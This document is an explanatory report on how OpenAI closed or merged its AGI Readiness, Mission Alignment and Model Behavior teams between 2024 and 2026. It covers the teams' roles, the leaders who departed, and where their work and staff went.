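# OpenAI's AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Model Behavior teams: what they did and where their work went

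## What were these teams, and where did they sit in OpenAI?

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Between October 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed or merged three small teams whose work related to that mission: AGI Readiness, Model Behavior and Mission Alignment. The teams did different jobs, though people often group them together as "safety teams". AGI Readiness advised OpenAI's leaders on whether the company and the world were prepared for more capable AI. Mission Alignment explained and promoted the company's mission to its staff and the public. Model Behavior worked on the models and shaped how ChatGPT treats the people who use it.

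Some of the confusion comes from news coverage. The headline of NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, a CNBC report from October 2024, uses the common label "safety team", but the article describes an advisory job. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* calls the same team "a group responsible for developing safeguards", which suggests engineers working on a model. Miles Brundage, the policy researcher who led the team, wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that his job was "advising OpenAI executives and the OpenAI board on AGI readiness".

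OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI’s positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". By that definition, all three teams did safety work, and so does a good part of the rest of the company. We need narrower terms to identify what OpenAI lost or kept when a particular team closed.

### The kinds of work involved

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Fortune (2025) describes it as "keeping AI working toward human goals and values, not against them". OpenAI's best-known alignment group was Superalignment, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company disbanded it in May 2024.

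None of the three teams mainly did alignment research. Their work is better called alignment-adjacent, because it bears on whether AI turns out safe and beneficial. The boundary is not sharp, and Model Behavior sat closest to it, since stopping a model from flattering its users is arguably part of getting it to do what they would want on reflection. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment were much further from it.

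"Safety systems" is OpenAI's name for the part of the company that makes its current models safe to release and use. According to The Next Web, its former head, Johannes Heidecke, was in charge of model alignment, rule-based reward systems (in which an automated grader scores a model's answers against written rules during training) and tests for severe risks, so even this label covers some alignment work. Steven Adler, who joined in December 2020 to run product safety and later worked on AGI readiness, describes the daily work in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. He recalls that when he arrived, OpenAI had no content policy and its content filter was very inaccurate. He and his colleagues had to write a policy on which uses of the models they would accept, find the customers who broke it and decide what to do about them. One of his first improvements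 was to change how confident the filter had to be before it flagged a text.

Preparedness is narrower and concerns catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Much of it consists of dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its written policy for measuring these risks and deciding which safeguards a model needs. The company also had a team called Preparedness. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes in an update that OpenAI denies a report that it disbanded the team in July 2026.

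Policy researchers study what companies and governments should do about AI. They usually produce papers and advice on subjects such as frontier AI regulation or compute governance (using control over computing hardware to influence AI development). At OpenAI, this work overlapped with model testing more than the name suggests, which is one reason a single label never quite fits each team. Brundage credits the policy teams he led with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for faults. Adler, with a colleague, led dangerous capability evaluations from what he calls the governance team.

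Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. After initial training on a very large body of text, a model can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of answering a question. Developers therefore train it to imitate example answers. Next they have the model produce several answers to the same request, which people or another model rate. The developers use these ratings to derive a reward signal, a score that stands in for the raters' judgement, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model takes on the manner that scores well, so it becomes warmer if raters prefer a warm tone. If they prefer answers that agree with them, it drifts towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

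Anyone who wants to change how ChatGPT behaves has good reason to work close to post-training, where choices about examples and ratings directly affect the model. An adviser who writes a memo about society's readiness for AGI can affect a model only by persuading someone else to change it.

The last is product, the work of building the applications people use. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) describes the Applications side of the company as "the org responsible for how our research reaches and benefits the world". OpenAI has been pulling research and product closer together. In March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman wrote in *Leadership updates* (2025) that Mark Chen would take on a larger role as Chief Research Officer and "tightly integrate research and product development". Five months later, Chen sent a memo announcing the merger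 of Model Behavior into the post-training group.

### The three teams compared

| Team | Purpose | Leader | Approximate size | Announced or first known | End | Reporting line | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for increasingly capable AI | Miles Brundage | Not found | Start date not found; in existence by October 2024 | Closure announced 23 October 2024 | Not found; its leader advised executives and the board | Economic research to the chief economist; remaining staff to various teams; some projects to Mission Alignment |
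| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting OpenAI's mission to staff and public | Joshua Achiam | 7 | Announced 25 September 2024 | Early 2026; reported that February | Altman, at the launch | Staff to other teams; Achiam became chief futurist |
| Model Behavior | The models' personality, including sycophancy, political bias and OpenAI's stance on AI consciousness | Joanne Jang | 14 | Start date not found; in existence by August 2025 | Merger announced in August 2025 | Not found before the merger; afterwards Max Schwarzer, who led Post Training | The Post Training team; Jang left to start OAI Labs, a new research group within OpenAI |

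AGI Readiness has the best firsthand account of these teams because its leader, Brundage, wrote at length about its closure, though he doesn't say when it was founded, how many people it had, or whom he reported to. He led Policy Research before AGI Readiness, and he describes Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness as his latest role after more than six years at the company. Adler likewise lists AGI readiness last among the things he worked on, well after the preparations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Both accounts are consistent with the team being fairly young when it closed, but they don't prove it. The team was large enough to have a sub-team, Economic Research, under Pamela Mishkin.

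The figures for Model Behavior are second-hand, from TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into post training* (2025), which relays a report by the technology site TechCrunch. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the changes to TechCrunch. The article calls Jang the team's founding leader, so the team began under her, but the date is unknown here. The headcount for Mission Alignment comes from Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news and reported that OpenAI had transferred all seven employees to other teams.

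Accounts of Mission Alignment's purpose differ somewhat. In September 2024 Altman wrote that Achiam would report to him and work across the company to get "all pieces (and culture) right" for the mission to succeed. By the time the team closed, OpenAI described it more modestly. The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team* quotes a spokesperson who called it "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission". In both descriptions, the "alignment" in the team's name refers to the company and its mission, not to the training of models.

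The three teams had quite different places in OpenAI. Mission Alignment initially reported directly to the chief executive. Executives and the board listened to Brundage, but it is unclear whom he reported to. Model Behavior, a group of researchers, ended up in the part of the research organisation that trains the finished models.

### The order of events

Altman announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, while AGI Readiness was still running, so the dates do not suggest that it was created as a replacement. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said the same day that she was leaving. Four weeks later, on Wednesday 23 October, Brundage announced that he would leave that Friday, as Fortune (2024) reported, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. In the same post, he said that his AGI Readiness team would be broken up.

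The two teams overlapped for about a month. Brundage wrote that he was working with Achiam to transfer certain projects to "the Mission Alignment team he is building", which suggests that the newer team was still taking shape. It is unknown whether OpenAI's leaders already expected AGI Readiness to close when they announced Mission Alignment. If they did, the new team might have been a planned successor. Going by the public dates alone, it was an existing team that took over part of a departing colleague's work.

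Model Behavior was the next team to change, when Chen's memo moved it into Post Training in August 2025. According to TechBriefly's summary, the reason was that a model's personality had become a critical factor in its development. Mission Alignment continued for several more months, lasting roughly sixteen months in all. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it "in recent weeks", and *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) repeated the report on 12 February. At about the same time, Achiam wrote in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, published in an OpenAI newsletter, that he had most recently been Head of Mission Alignment and would now study how the world will change in response to AI.

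AGI Readiness broke up as its leader left the company, and its people and projects went to several different places. Model Behavior moved as a group into a larger team, Post Training, without its founder. Mission Alignment's staff moved to other teams, while its leader stayed at OpenAI under a new title. "Disbanded" is a defensible description of AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, but it is misleading for Model Behavior, which continued as a group.

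This raises two questions. The first is which of the teams' tasks were reassigned and which stopped. OpenAI's spokesperson said of Mission Alignment that its work "continues throughout the organization", but named no person or team responsible, which makes the claim hard to check. The second is whether the work kept any influence over what OpenAI builds and releases. That depends on reporting lines and on decision rights, meaning formal authority to approve, delay or block something such as a model launch. Work may continue after a team closes but lose its access to the people who decide, or a team may give up its independence and gain more direct influence over how the models behave.

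## What did the AGI Readiness team do, and why was it closed?

AGI Readiness grew out of an older group, Policy Research, and some of the work people remember it for probably dates from that earlier period. Brundage joined OpenAI as a research scientist on its Policy team, after a doctorate on the social side of science and technology and stints at Oxford and the US Department of Energy. He later led both Policy Research and AGI Readiness, and he lists their achievements together in his farewell post.

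Brundage's remit narrowed over time. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that Brundage had once worked on safety testing methods and on current national and international AI governance. By the end he dealt only with the prospect of a superhuman AGI. Over the same years, OpenAI hired senior people with political experience. Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, oversaw its first outreach to governments, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative, became vice president of global affairs. According to Meyer, they took over some of Brundage's near-term policy research.

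Rosie Campbell, who left soon after Brundage, joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the API, the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. She then moved to Policy Research, where she worked closely with Brundage on governance and AGI readiness. Adler had also started in product safety before turning to AGI.

### What the team produced

Besides starting the external red teaming, Brundage's teams led the work on OpenAI's first several system cards, by his account. In a red-teaming exercise, a chemist from outside the company might try to get instructions for a toxin out of a model before its release. The developer can then retrain the model, add filters or restrict its use, and test again. A system card, which the developer publishes alongside a model, summarizes such tests, the risks they revealed and what the company did about them.

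The team also researched AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, for instance by browsing the web or running code, with less supervision than a chatbot gets. Governing agents means settling questions such as which actions a person must approve first, how someone can stop an agent that goes wrong, and who is responsible for any damage. Campbell lists the governance of agentic systems among her subjects, along with dangerous capability evaluations and digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* quotes a similar list from Adler that includes agent safety and control. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Adler also co-authored a paper on personhood credentials, a proposed way for people to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. It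 is unclear whether that paper was a team project.

In his account of how much his teams influenced OpenAI's releases, Brundage is an insider describing his own work. Campbell's and Adler's lists support his description of what people worked on, but they don't show how often the company acted on the results.

The project most clearly tied to AGI Readiness itself was a framework of "levels of AI", which Brundage said his team had lately been fleshing out. He thought the term AGI misleading because it suggests a single line that a system has either crossed or not. With a scale, a company can ask what it should have in place at each step. The Decoder listed the five levels that OpenAI was using internally in 2024:

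- Level 1: chatbots that handle natural language
- Level 2: "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a person can
- Level 3: agents that can take actions
- Level 4: "innovators" that can make new inventions
- Level 5: systems that can do the work of an entire organisation

Managers told staff at the time that the company was close to level 2. The Decoder equated level 5 with AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

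Brundage hoped that he and OpenAI would publish a paper on the levels before long. Later coverage mentions an internal paper called "Five Levels of AGI", then still unpublished, which may or may not be the one Brundage's team was drafting. TMCnet, a trade blog and not a strong source, relayed reports that the paper had become an issue in negotiations between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under their contract, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's future models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, so any official account of the stages leading to AGI could have had commercial consequences. The clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, so that obstacle to publication, if it was one, appears to be gone. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since released the paper.

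The rest of the team's output was advice. Brundage wrote that he had told executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, but he did not publish that advice. Neither he nor Campbell mentions any power to approve, delay or block a release, so as far as the public record shows, the people the team advised were free to do something else. Consistent with this, Brundage argued that culture matters especially at an AI company because regulation leaves most of the decisions to the people who work there.

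### Why Brundage left

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving and declined to rank them. One was research that he could not do or publish at OpenAI. He had no time for several topics he thought important, and he believed his work on some of them would have more effect elsewhere. Publishing had also become difficult because OpenAI was so prominent and its outputs were "reviewed from so many different angles". That phrase could refer to internal review, outside scrutiny or both.

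He also wanted independence. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation when you belong to it and work with its people every day, and that outsiders are right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. Independence mattered for his argument that AI was improving very quickly and governments needed to act sooner, because people often dismiss such claims as hype when they come from the industry.

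The remaining reason was that he had largely finished his work at OpenAI. He distinguished OpenAI's readiness for more capable systems from the world's readiness to manage them, which includes regulating OpenAI. He had already given his advice on OpenAI's readiness, and he thought he could do more to improve the world's readiness from outside the company.

Brundage wrote that he had not always agreed with OpenAI on publication review, but that some constraints are reasonable in industry and that he had helped write several versions of the company's policies. Still, he complained that "for me the constraints have become too much". Some coverage made him sound angrier than he was. Meyer wrote that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what Brundage could say in published research, and Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article critical of OpenAI, concluded that the company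 was policing his publications too harshly.

His most quoted line was that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab is ready for AGI, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He treated whether the company is on track to be ready in time as a separate question, and left it open. He described recent additions to the board as steps in the right direction, though he expected the remaining gaps to keep him in AI policy for the rest of his career. He also raised the question of whether people should work at OpenAI, and answered that they should in many or most cases, recommending its work on safety and security in particular.

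His message to colleagues, which Obsolete reproduces, makes him look less like a silenced dissenter. He told them they had an obligation to speak up, and that people usually overestimate the personal downsides of raising a concern. He warned that OpenAI would make bad decisions if it gave in to groupthink. He also wrote that the company had limited time to improve its culture and processes, including how it made decisions about using models internally before any public release.

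Brundage may have had reasons to restrain his criticism of OpenAI in the post. Altman and others commented on drafts, so Brundage knew how his former employer would receive it. OpenAI had also offered him funding, API credits and early access to models for his next project, with a promise not to review his publications, and he had not yet decided whether to accept. Obsolete suggests another reason for restraint. If someone who cares about safety leaves in public anger, similar people may be discouraged from joining, which does harm if the company can still change. The article also quotes a reader who inferred that the executives were not listening, because Brundage had finished giving advice.

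These readings are possible, but they rest on what he left out, and Obsolete acknowledges that he may have had few complaints. His later comments are sharper, though they concern the whole industry. In January 2026 he told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts on safety and that "they kind of write their own rules". He said he had learned this at OpenAI. He was criticizing how much companies can decide for themselves, which would apply even to a company whose leaders listened to him.

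### Did the closure cause his departure?

Brundage announced his resignation and the team's closure together, but his announcement suggests that he decided to leave first, rather than in response to the closure. He opens with his decision and explains what will happen to the staff only near the end, in the future tense, as an arrangement he is helping to organise. He does not list losing the team among his reasons for leaving. Campbell, explaining her own departure, also says he left before the team was dissolved.

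Brundage wrote that Economic Research had been part of AGI Readiness "until recently" and would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The team may therefore have started shrinking before Brundage resigned. Meyer speculated that losing the economists, after losing some of the near-term policy research, might have been the final straw. He compared it with what people in Silicon Valley call "getting layered", when a growing company puts newly hired senior staff over its early employees. Meyer acknowledged that Brundage's post did not mention this, and Brundage did not immediately respond to his request for comment.

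This evidence suggests that Brundage's departure led to the closure, and that the earlier narrowing of his job may have contributed to his departure. In a statement to Quartz, OpenAI supported his decision to do research outside industry, thanked him and said it looked forward to learning from his work, but did not explain why it closed the team instead of appointing a successor. A plausible explanation is that AGI Readiness depended heavily on him. Its name was part of his job title, and it advised the executives and directors he spoke to. Even so, OpenAI could have given someone else the job, but it chose to spread the remaining staff across the company.

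### What happened to the people and projects

Brundage did not name the projects that were to go to Mission Alignment, so it is impossible to trace most of the team's unfinished work to that group. There is better evidence of what individual researchers thought they could still do at OpenAI.

Campbell left in late 2024, after almost three and a half years at OpenAI. In a farewell message on the company's Slack, she wrote that after Brundage's departure and the dissolution of AGI Readiness, she believed she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively from outside the company. She was glad it had supported a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research" that becomes important if one takes seriously the possibility that AI will transform society, but she could not see a place for herself to continue it there. She also wrote that some of the past year's changes and the loss of many people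 who shaped the culture had unsettled her. She asked her colleagues to consider that OpenAI's current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

This is the most direct evidence that the closure ended some of the team's work. Campbell had done that work, and she explicitly links her departure to the closure. But she was describing her own prospects, and other teams covered parts of her portfolio. OpenAI's Preparedness team also ran evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Model Behavior dealt with OpenAI's stance on AI consciousness, though deciding what the product tells users is much narrower than researching whether AI systems can suffer. Open-ended research on questions that didn't yet need answers for a product or release seems to have been left without a team.

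Adler left in mid-November 2024, about three weeks after the announcement, but didn't make his departure public until late January. Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Adler called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble". His criticism was of competition between companies and countries, so he shouldn't be counted as having resigned over the team. He has since written in favour of a minimum testing period for the most capable models. Still, by about the end of 2024, at least three people who had worked on AGI readiness at OpenAI had left. We can't say what share of the team they were without knowing its size.

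### The economic research team after the move

Economic Research is the only part of the old team with a clear later history. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September 2025, frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least one other member had left in the preceding months. Gizmodo reported that Cunningham went to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

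Both outlets were relaying a report by the magazine WIRED, whose account of the message came from unnamed sources, so the details deserve some caution. Cunningham's charge, that the company's interests seemed to be shaping what the team produced, was more serious than Brundage's complaint that the rules were too tight for what he wanted to write. But the two men did the same kind of work and complained about a year apart, and moving the economists under a chief economist evidently did not resolve the problem.

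Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill set needed* (August 2026) reports that the team has roughly a dozen people, including economists, data scientists and former government workers, and that Chatterji is looking to hire more. At a European Central Bank forum in Sintra in June 2026, he divided the team's work into three areas: jobs and growth, the adoption of AI by businesses, and economics after AGI, according to ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026). The last area includes recursive self-improvement, in which a model improves itself and its abilities grow faster and faster. Chatterji admitted that the usual tools of economics do not handle this well. OpenAI therefore still has people assigned to at least one question of the kind AGI Readiness existed to ask.

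Most of the recent publications concern how people use AI now. In February 2026 Chatterji told The Indian Express (*‘India is poised to lead global AI adoption’*) that his job required him to stick close to the data, and he announced Signals, a database of how people use AI. *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) looks at workers who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. OpenAI filed it under "Global Affairs" on its website, which puts the economists' research next to the company's policy and government work but does not establish whom they report to.

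OpenAI's December 2026 report *The demand for frontier intelligence* is a good example of the style. The researchers tracked business customers from 20 April to 22 November and found that weekly requests per active user grew 3.5-fold for the most capable models and 1.4-fold overall. They then compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and marketing, to see whether usage grew faster where a new model had improved more on relevant tasks. The correlation was a modest 0.34, and they acknowledged that test scores leave much of the growth unexplained. This is useful empirical research into demand for OpenAI's products. The economic questions Brundage listed in 2024 were quite different. He wanted to know how to tax an economy in which AI does much of the work, how to share the gains, and what happens to a society that no longer requires people to have jobs.

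The team's published findings are not all good news. It uses GDPval, a test in which graders compare a model's work with a human professional's on real tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or building a financial model. Chatterji said in Sintra that the newest models matched or beat people in about 80 per cent of cases, though he stressed that these were selected office tasks and not whole jobs. Such a result is good advertising for the product but will also worry many office workers, which is partly why it is hard for outsiders to judge whether anyone is filtering the findings.

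OpenAI now seems to give some staff more room to speculate. *The future of the firm*, by Asirvatham and Mokski, discusses how AI might change the way companies are organised, including whether workers will have less agency and whether pay will become more unequal. Mokski also co-wrote the December report. Their essay appeared on a new OpenAI platform for "independent voices", with a note that it gives their views and not the company's. This provides some of the freedom Brundage wanted, but it doesn't address Cunningham's concern, which was about research findings. A company can more easily host an essay about possible futures than a study showing that its product has put people out of work.

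### What Brundage has built since

Brundage continued to work on outside checks of AI companies, one of his old subjects. In 2025 he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank, and launched it publicly in January 2026. Kahn reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of work. OpenAI is among five companies that have offered it API credits. No single donor provides most of its funding, and the donors include current and former employees of AI companies, but no executives.

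Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to information that companies do not publish. The red teaming he helped start at OpenAI also used outsiders, but a company running such a programme can decide how much to show the testers and what to do with their findings, whereas an audit would hold it to a standard written by someone else.

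A paper by Brundage and more than 30 co-authors, published with the launch, sets out four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 resembles the outside testing that companies commission today, in which testers have limited access. Level 4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty. AVERI wants to run pilot projects but does not plan to become a large auditing firm. Brundage hopes that demand for audits will come from businesses that buy AI, insurers that make an audit a condition of cover, investors worried about hidden risks, and governments.

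There are practical difficulties, some of which he raises himself. Few people combine the technical and governance knowledge the work requires, and the companies they would audit can pay them far more. If demand grows too fast, auditors may produce many poor audits to meet deadlines and make a profit. As a remedy, he proposes a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to check the work of financial auditors. He also argues that AI gets far less outside scrutiny than technologies that could kill fewer people in a single incident. He used AI-generated scores for that comparison and warned readers not to take the details too seriously.

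By April 2026 Brundage was discussing the weaknesses of the new state laws on advanced AI in California and New York. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) summarises the conversation, in which he also made AVERI's case for examining the organisations that build AI systems as well as individual models. An auditor taking that approach would presumably ask who inside a company hears a warning and whether that person has the authority to act on it.

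## Was the Mission Alignment team an alignment team, and what replaced it?

Mission Alignment began with a note Altman sent to all staff about how OpenAI would manage without Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew, and Barret Zoph, who ran post-training. All three had announced their resignations on 25 September 2024. Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reproduces the note, in which one sentence gave Achiam "a new role as Head of Mission Alignment". Altman did not mention a team, which Achiam seems to have assembled over the following weeks.

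OpenAI had reasons at the time to reassure people about its mission. According to *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024), the company was planning to end its non-profit board's control while it sought new investment at a reported valuation of $150 billion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had recently said that half of its AI safety staff had left within several months. Altman did not connect the new job with any of this in his note, but the note does contain a more mundane possible explanation. He wrote that he had spent most of the past year on the non-technical parts of the company and now wanted to spend most of his time on technology and products. Somebody else would then have to look after the mission and the culture.

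### What the job was supposed to be

Altman described the job as being about OpenAI itself, including its culture. He named Achiam as one of six people reporting to him, alongside the leaders of research, the applied team and information security, which made the post senior, at least on paper. If OpenAI's habits or incentives were pulling it away from its mission, Achiam was the obvious person to notice, but Altman did not say what Achiam could do about it.

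OpenAI's official biography of Achiam has a different emphasis, describing him as helping the organisation with "defining and evangelizing the mission". Evangelizing is promotion, but defining the mission could be a serious responsibility, because "benefits all of humanity" can be interpreted in very different ways.

The biography accompanies OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the transcript of a public conversation. Achiam's own account of the job in that conversation sounds more like research. He joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and worked on technical safety. He came to believe that an algorithm cannot settle every question about what is safe, because society has to negotiate which risks are acceptable. In his view, people first have to tell each other which outcomes they want and which they fear. Someone then has to turn their answers into specifications that everyone can accept, and engineers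 build technology that meets those specifications.

He said that as head of mission alignment he focused on how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use it to help people, and whether there were new kinds of risk that current safety frameworks would miss. He also spent a lot of time talking to people outside the field about the pressures in their lives.

By February 2026, after the team had closed, OpenAI's spokesperson was calling it a support function for explaining "our mission and the impact of AI", The Indian Express reported. "The impact of AI" could cover some of Achiam's research, but only as a subject to explain to others.

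The spokesperson's description is narrower than what Altman announced. He wanted someone to help get the company right, whereas the spokesperson described people who helped others understand it. Those are different jobs, because a team can explain a mission well to new employees while the company drifts away from it.

The timing of the narrowing is less clear. OpenAI had an incentive to make the team sound minor in February 2026, when reporters were asking why it had closed a group with "alignment" in its name. But when Achiam described the team's work two weeks later, he also said little about the internal work that Altman had emphasised, and did not mention reviewing the company's decisions or changing its culture. He was speaking at an event hosted by OpenAI, where he was unlikely to discuss internal disagreements, so his silence is only weak evidence that the job had moved towards studying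 and explaining AI's effects before the spokesperson described it that way.

### The confusion with alignment research

None of these accounts describes the team as training models or testing whether they follow instructions, but some of the news coverage does. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that the team's central purpose was to make AI systems respond to human interests even in complex and adverse scenarios. It also said the team developed methods to make AI follow human intent consistently and to prevent catastrophic or uncontrollable behaviour.

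That nearly paraphrases OpenAI's description of a different group. In *Hello World*, the opening post of OpenAI's alignment research blog, the researchers write that AI should "consistently follow human intent", even in complicated real situations and when someone is trying to make it fail. They also want it to avoid catastrophic behaviour and to stay under human control and open to audit. The post is about technical research, particularly on AI capable of improving itself, and the blog is meant to be like a lab notebook for results that are too early or too narrow for a full paper.

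Panda made a similar mistake, writing that OpenAI formed Mission Alignment to keep its models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. She then called the team's closure the second time OpenAI had disbanded a core safety unit, after Superalignment. This puts a team that explained the mission in the same category as one that did alignment research, and it leaves out AGI Readiness. Data Phoenix more carefully tied the team to safe and trustworthy AI only in part, through work such as checking that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with its mission. That description is at least compatible with Altman's note.

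People could reasonably mistake Achiam's team for one that worked on the safety of the models, because "alignment" has a technical meaning in AI and he had worked on technical safety for years. He also had a reputation for defending safety inside the company. The Chinese technology journalist 徐 (2026), in *OpenAI权力洗牌*, recounts Achiam's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. At a meeting in 2018, Achiam had asked Musk whether developing AGI at Tesla would mean sacrificing safety, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy with an inscription urging him never to stop being a jackass for safety.

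OpenAI's alignment researchers were a separate group from Mission Alignment, with their own blog and their own recruitment. OpenAI has advertised, for instance, for an alignment programme manager to run two to four loosely defined alignment projects at a time. A reader of Infobae would wrongly think that closing Mission Alignment meant shutting down the group trying to keep OpenAI's models under human control. Alignment research had its own upheaval in the summer of 2026, but the closure of Mission Alignment did not cause it.

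The correction is only partly reassuring, though. Alignment research on models doesn't establish whether OpenAI's own intentions still serve its mission, and Altman's note seemed to give that question to Achiam. If he was working on it, OpenAI closed the only team whose name and remit were about that question.

Infobae called the team OpenAI's organisational conscience and said it had questioned internally whether the company should release certain technologies. The article cites no source for this claim, and neither Altman nor Achiam described the team as reviewing releases.

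### What the team left behind

Very little of Mission Alignment's work is public, including whatever it did with the projects from AGI Readiness. The Indian Express, Panda and Infobae reported on the closure without naming any paper, policy or programme the team produced, or any member apart from Achiam.

Most of what remains visible is Achiam's own work. Altman thanked him and two colleagues for reviewing drafts of *Three Observations*, an essay on AGI, so Achiam evidently had some access to the chief executive's thinking on the subject. In 2025 he gave a talk at The Curve, an AI conference, on the challenge of what OpenAI calls the Intelligence Age. He also wrote a paper on AI and international security with others at OpenAI, which came out around the time the team closed. OpenAI presented it as work from his next job, but he had probably started it earlier, because international security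 was one of his main subjects as head of mission alignment.

The team published little, so nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether it was effective, and OpenAI could close it without having to explain what would happen to any particular piece of work. The team was not necessarily idle, since advising executives and working on a company's culture rarely produce anything an outsider can read.

### The closure and the claim of continuity

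Platformer counted seven people on the team, while Infobae and Data Phoenix put it at six or seven. According to Panda, OpenAI called the change a "routine reorganisation". Infobae reported that the staff would supposedly keep working on related subjects, but OpenAI did not detail their new jobs.

Whether the work "continues throughout the organization", as OpenAI says, depends largely on which description of the work one accepts. If the team explained OpenAI's mission to the public, the claim is true and easy to check. The company's Global Affairs staff publish a newsletter about AI and its effects, and one of them hosted Achiam's February event at the OpenAI Forum, the company's programme of talks for outsiders. Explaining the mission to employees is harder to observe, but presumably many people at a company of OpenAI's size do some of it.

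If the team was supposed to help the whole company stay in a position to fulfil its mission, the claim is much harder to assess. Without a named successor, work that is shared across the company can easily be neglected because nobody has time for it. The spokesperson described the team as a support function, and that version of its work is the easiest to continue without the team.

### Achiam as chief futurist

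The team's work continued most directly in Achiam's next job. In the newsletter post announcing it, Achiam wrote that he and Jason Pruet would look both for what could go wrong and for beneficial trends to accelerate. Pruet is a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community. Only Pruet is known to have joined Achiam in the new office, whereas the Mission Alignment team had about seven people.

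Achiam divided AI's effects into four areas: social life, the economy, science and technology, and security. He was especially interested in how changes in one would affect the others. For example, a scientific advance might make a product much cheaper to produce. Older firms would then have to adapt or close, which would change the lives of people who depended on them. He doubted that markets would always adjust fast enough and thought governments should consider new or larger social safety nets.

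The paper on international security, which Achiam wrote with Pruet, Makanju and Jonathan Reiber, is the most substantial publication from this period. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, summarised its argument in the same newsletter. Experts disagree widely about how quickly AI will improve and spread, which is dangerous because governments that expect different futures are more likely to misjudge each other. AI could also strengthen a state in scientific research, logistics, intelligence and planning all at once, so that a small lead grows into a large one. Baker concluded that governments should start adapting before the evidence is settled. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it also serves OpenAI's interests, since the company wants governments to adopt its products.

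Achiam's other main theme was test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering a question. A model that uses more of it can explore more possibilities and will often find a better answer. At the February event he compared this with chess, where a program that looks ten moves ahead will almost always beat one that looks five ahead. A country with much more computing power might devise better strategies than its rivals. Its rivals would want to catch up, and might feel threatened if they could not. He called for research on how to defuse such situations, comparable to the work on nuclear crises in the 1950s and 1960s.

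One weakness of the comparison is that a chess program knows the rules and can see the whole board, whereas a government planning for a conflict has to guess at much of what matters, and more thinking doesn't supply the missing information. But Achiam offered the example as a starting point and said the subject needed systematic study.

This work was about the consequences of AI, and was done at some distance from the people building it. When an audience member asked how AGI differed from existing systems, Achiam said he thought those systems were already close to it, but that OpenAI's researchers were the real authorities. He was similarly modest about his part in the company's decisions, saying he liked to join discussions about how its technology would appear in the world, give his "two cents" and argue for the public interest.

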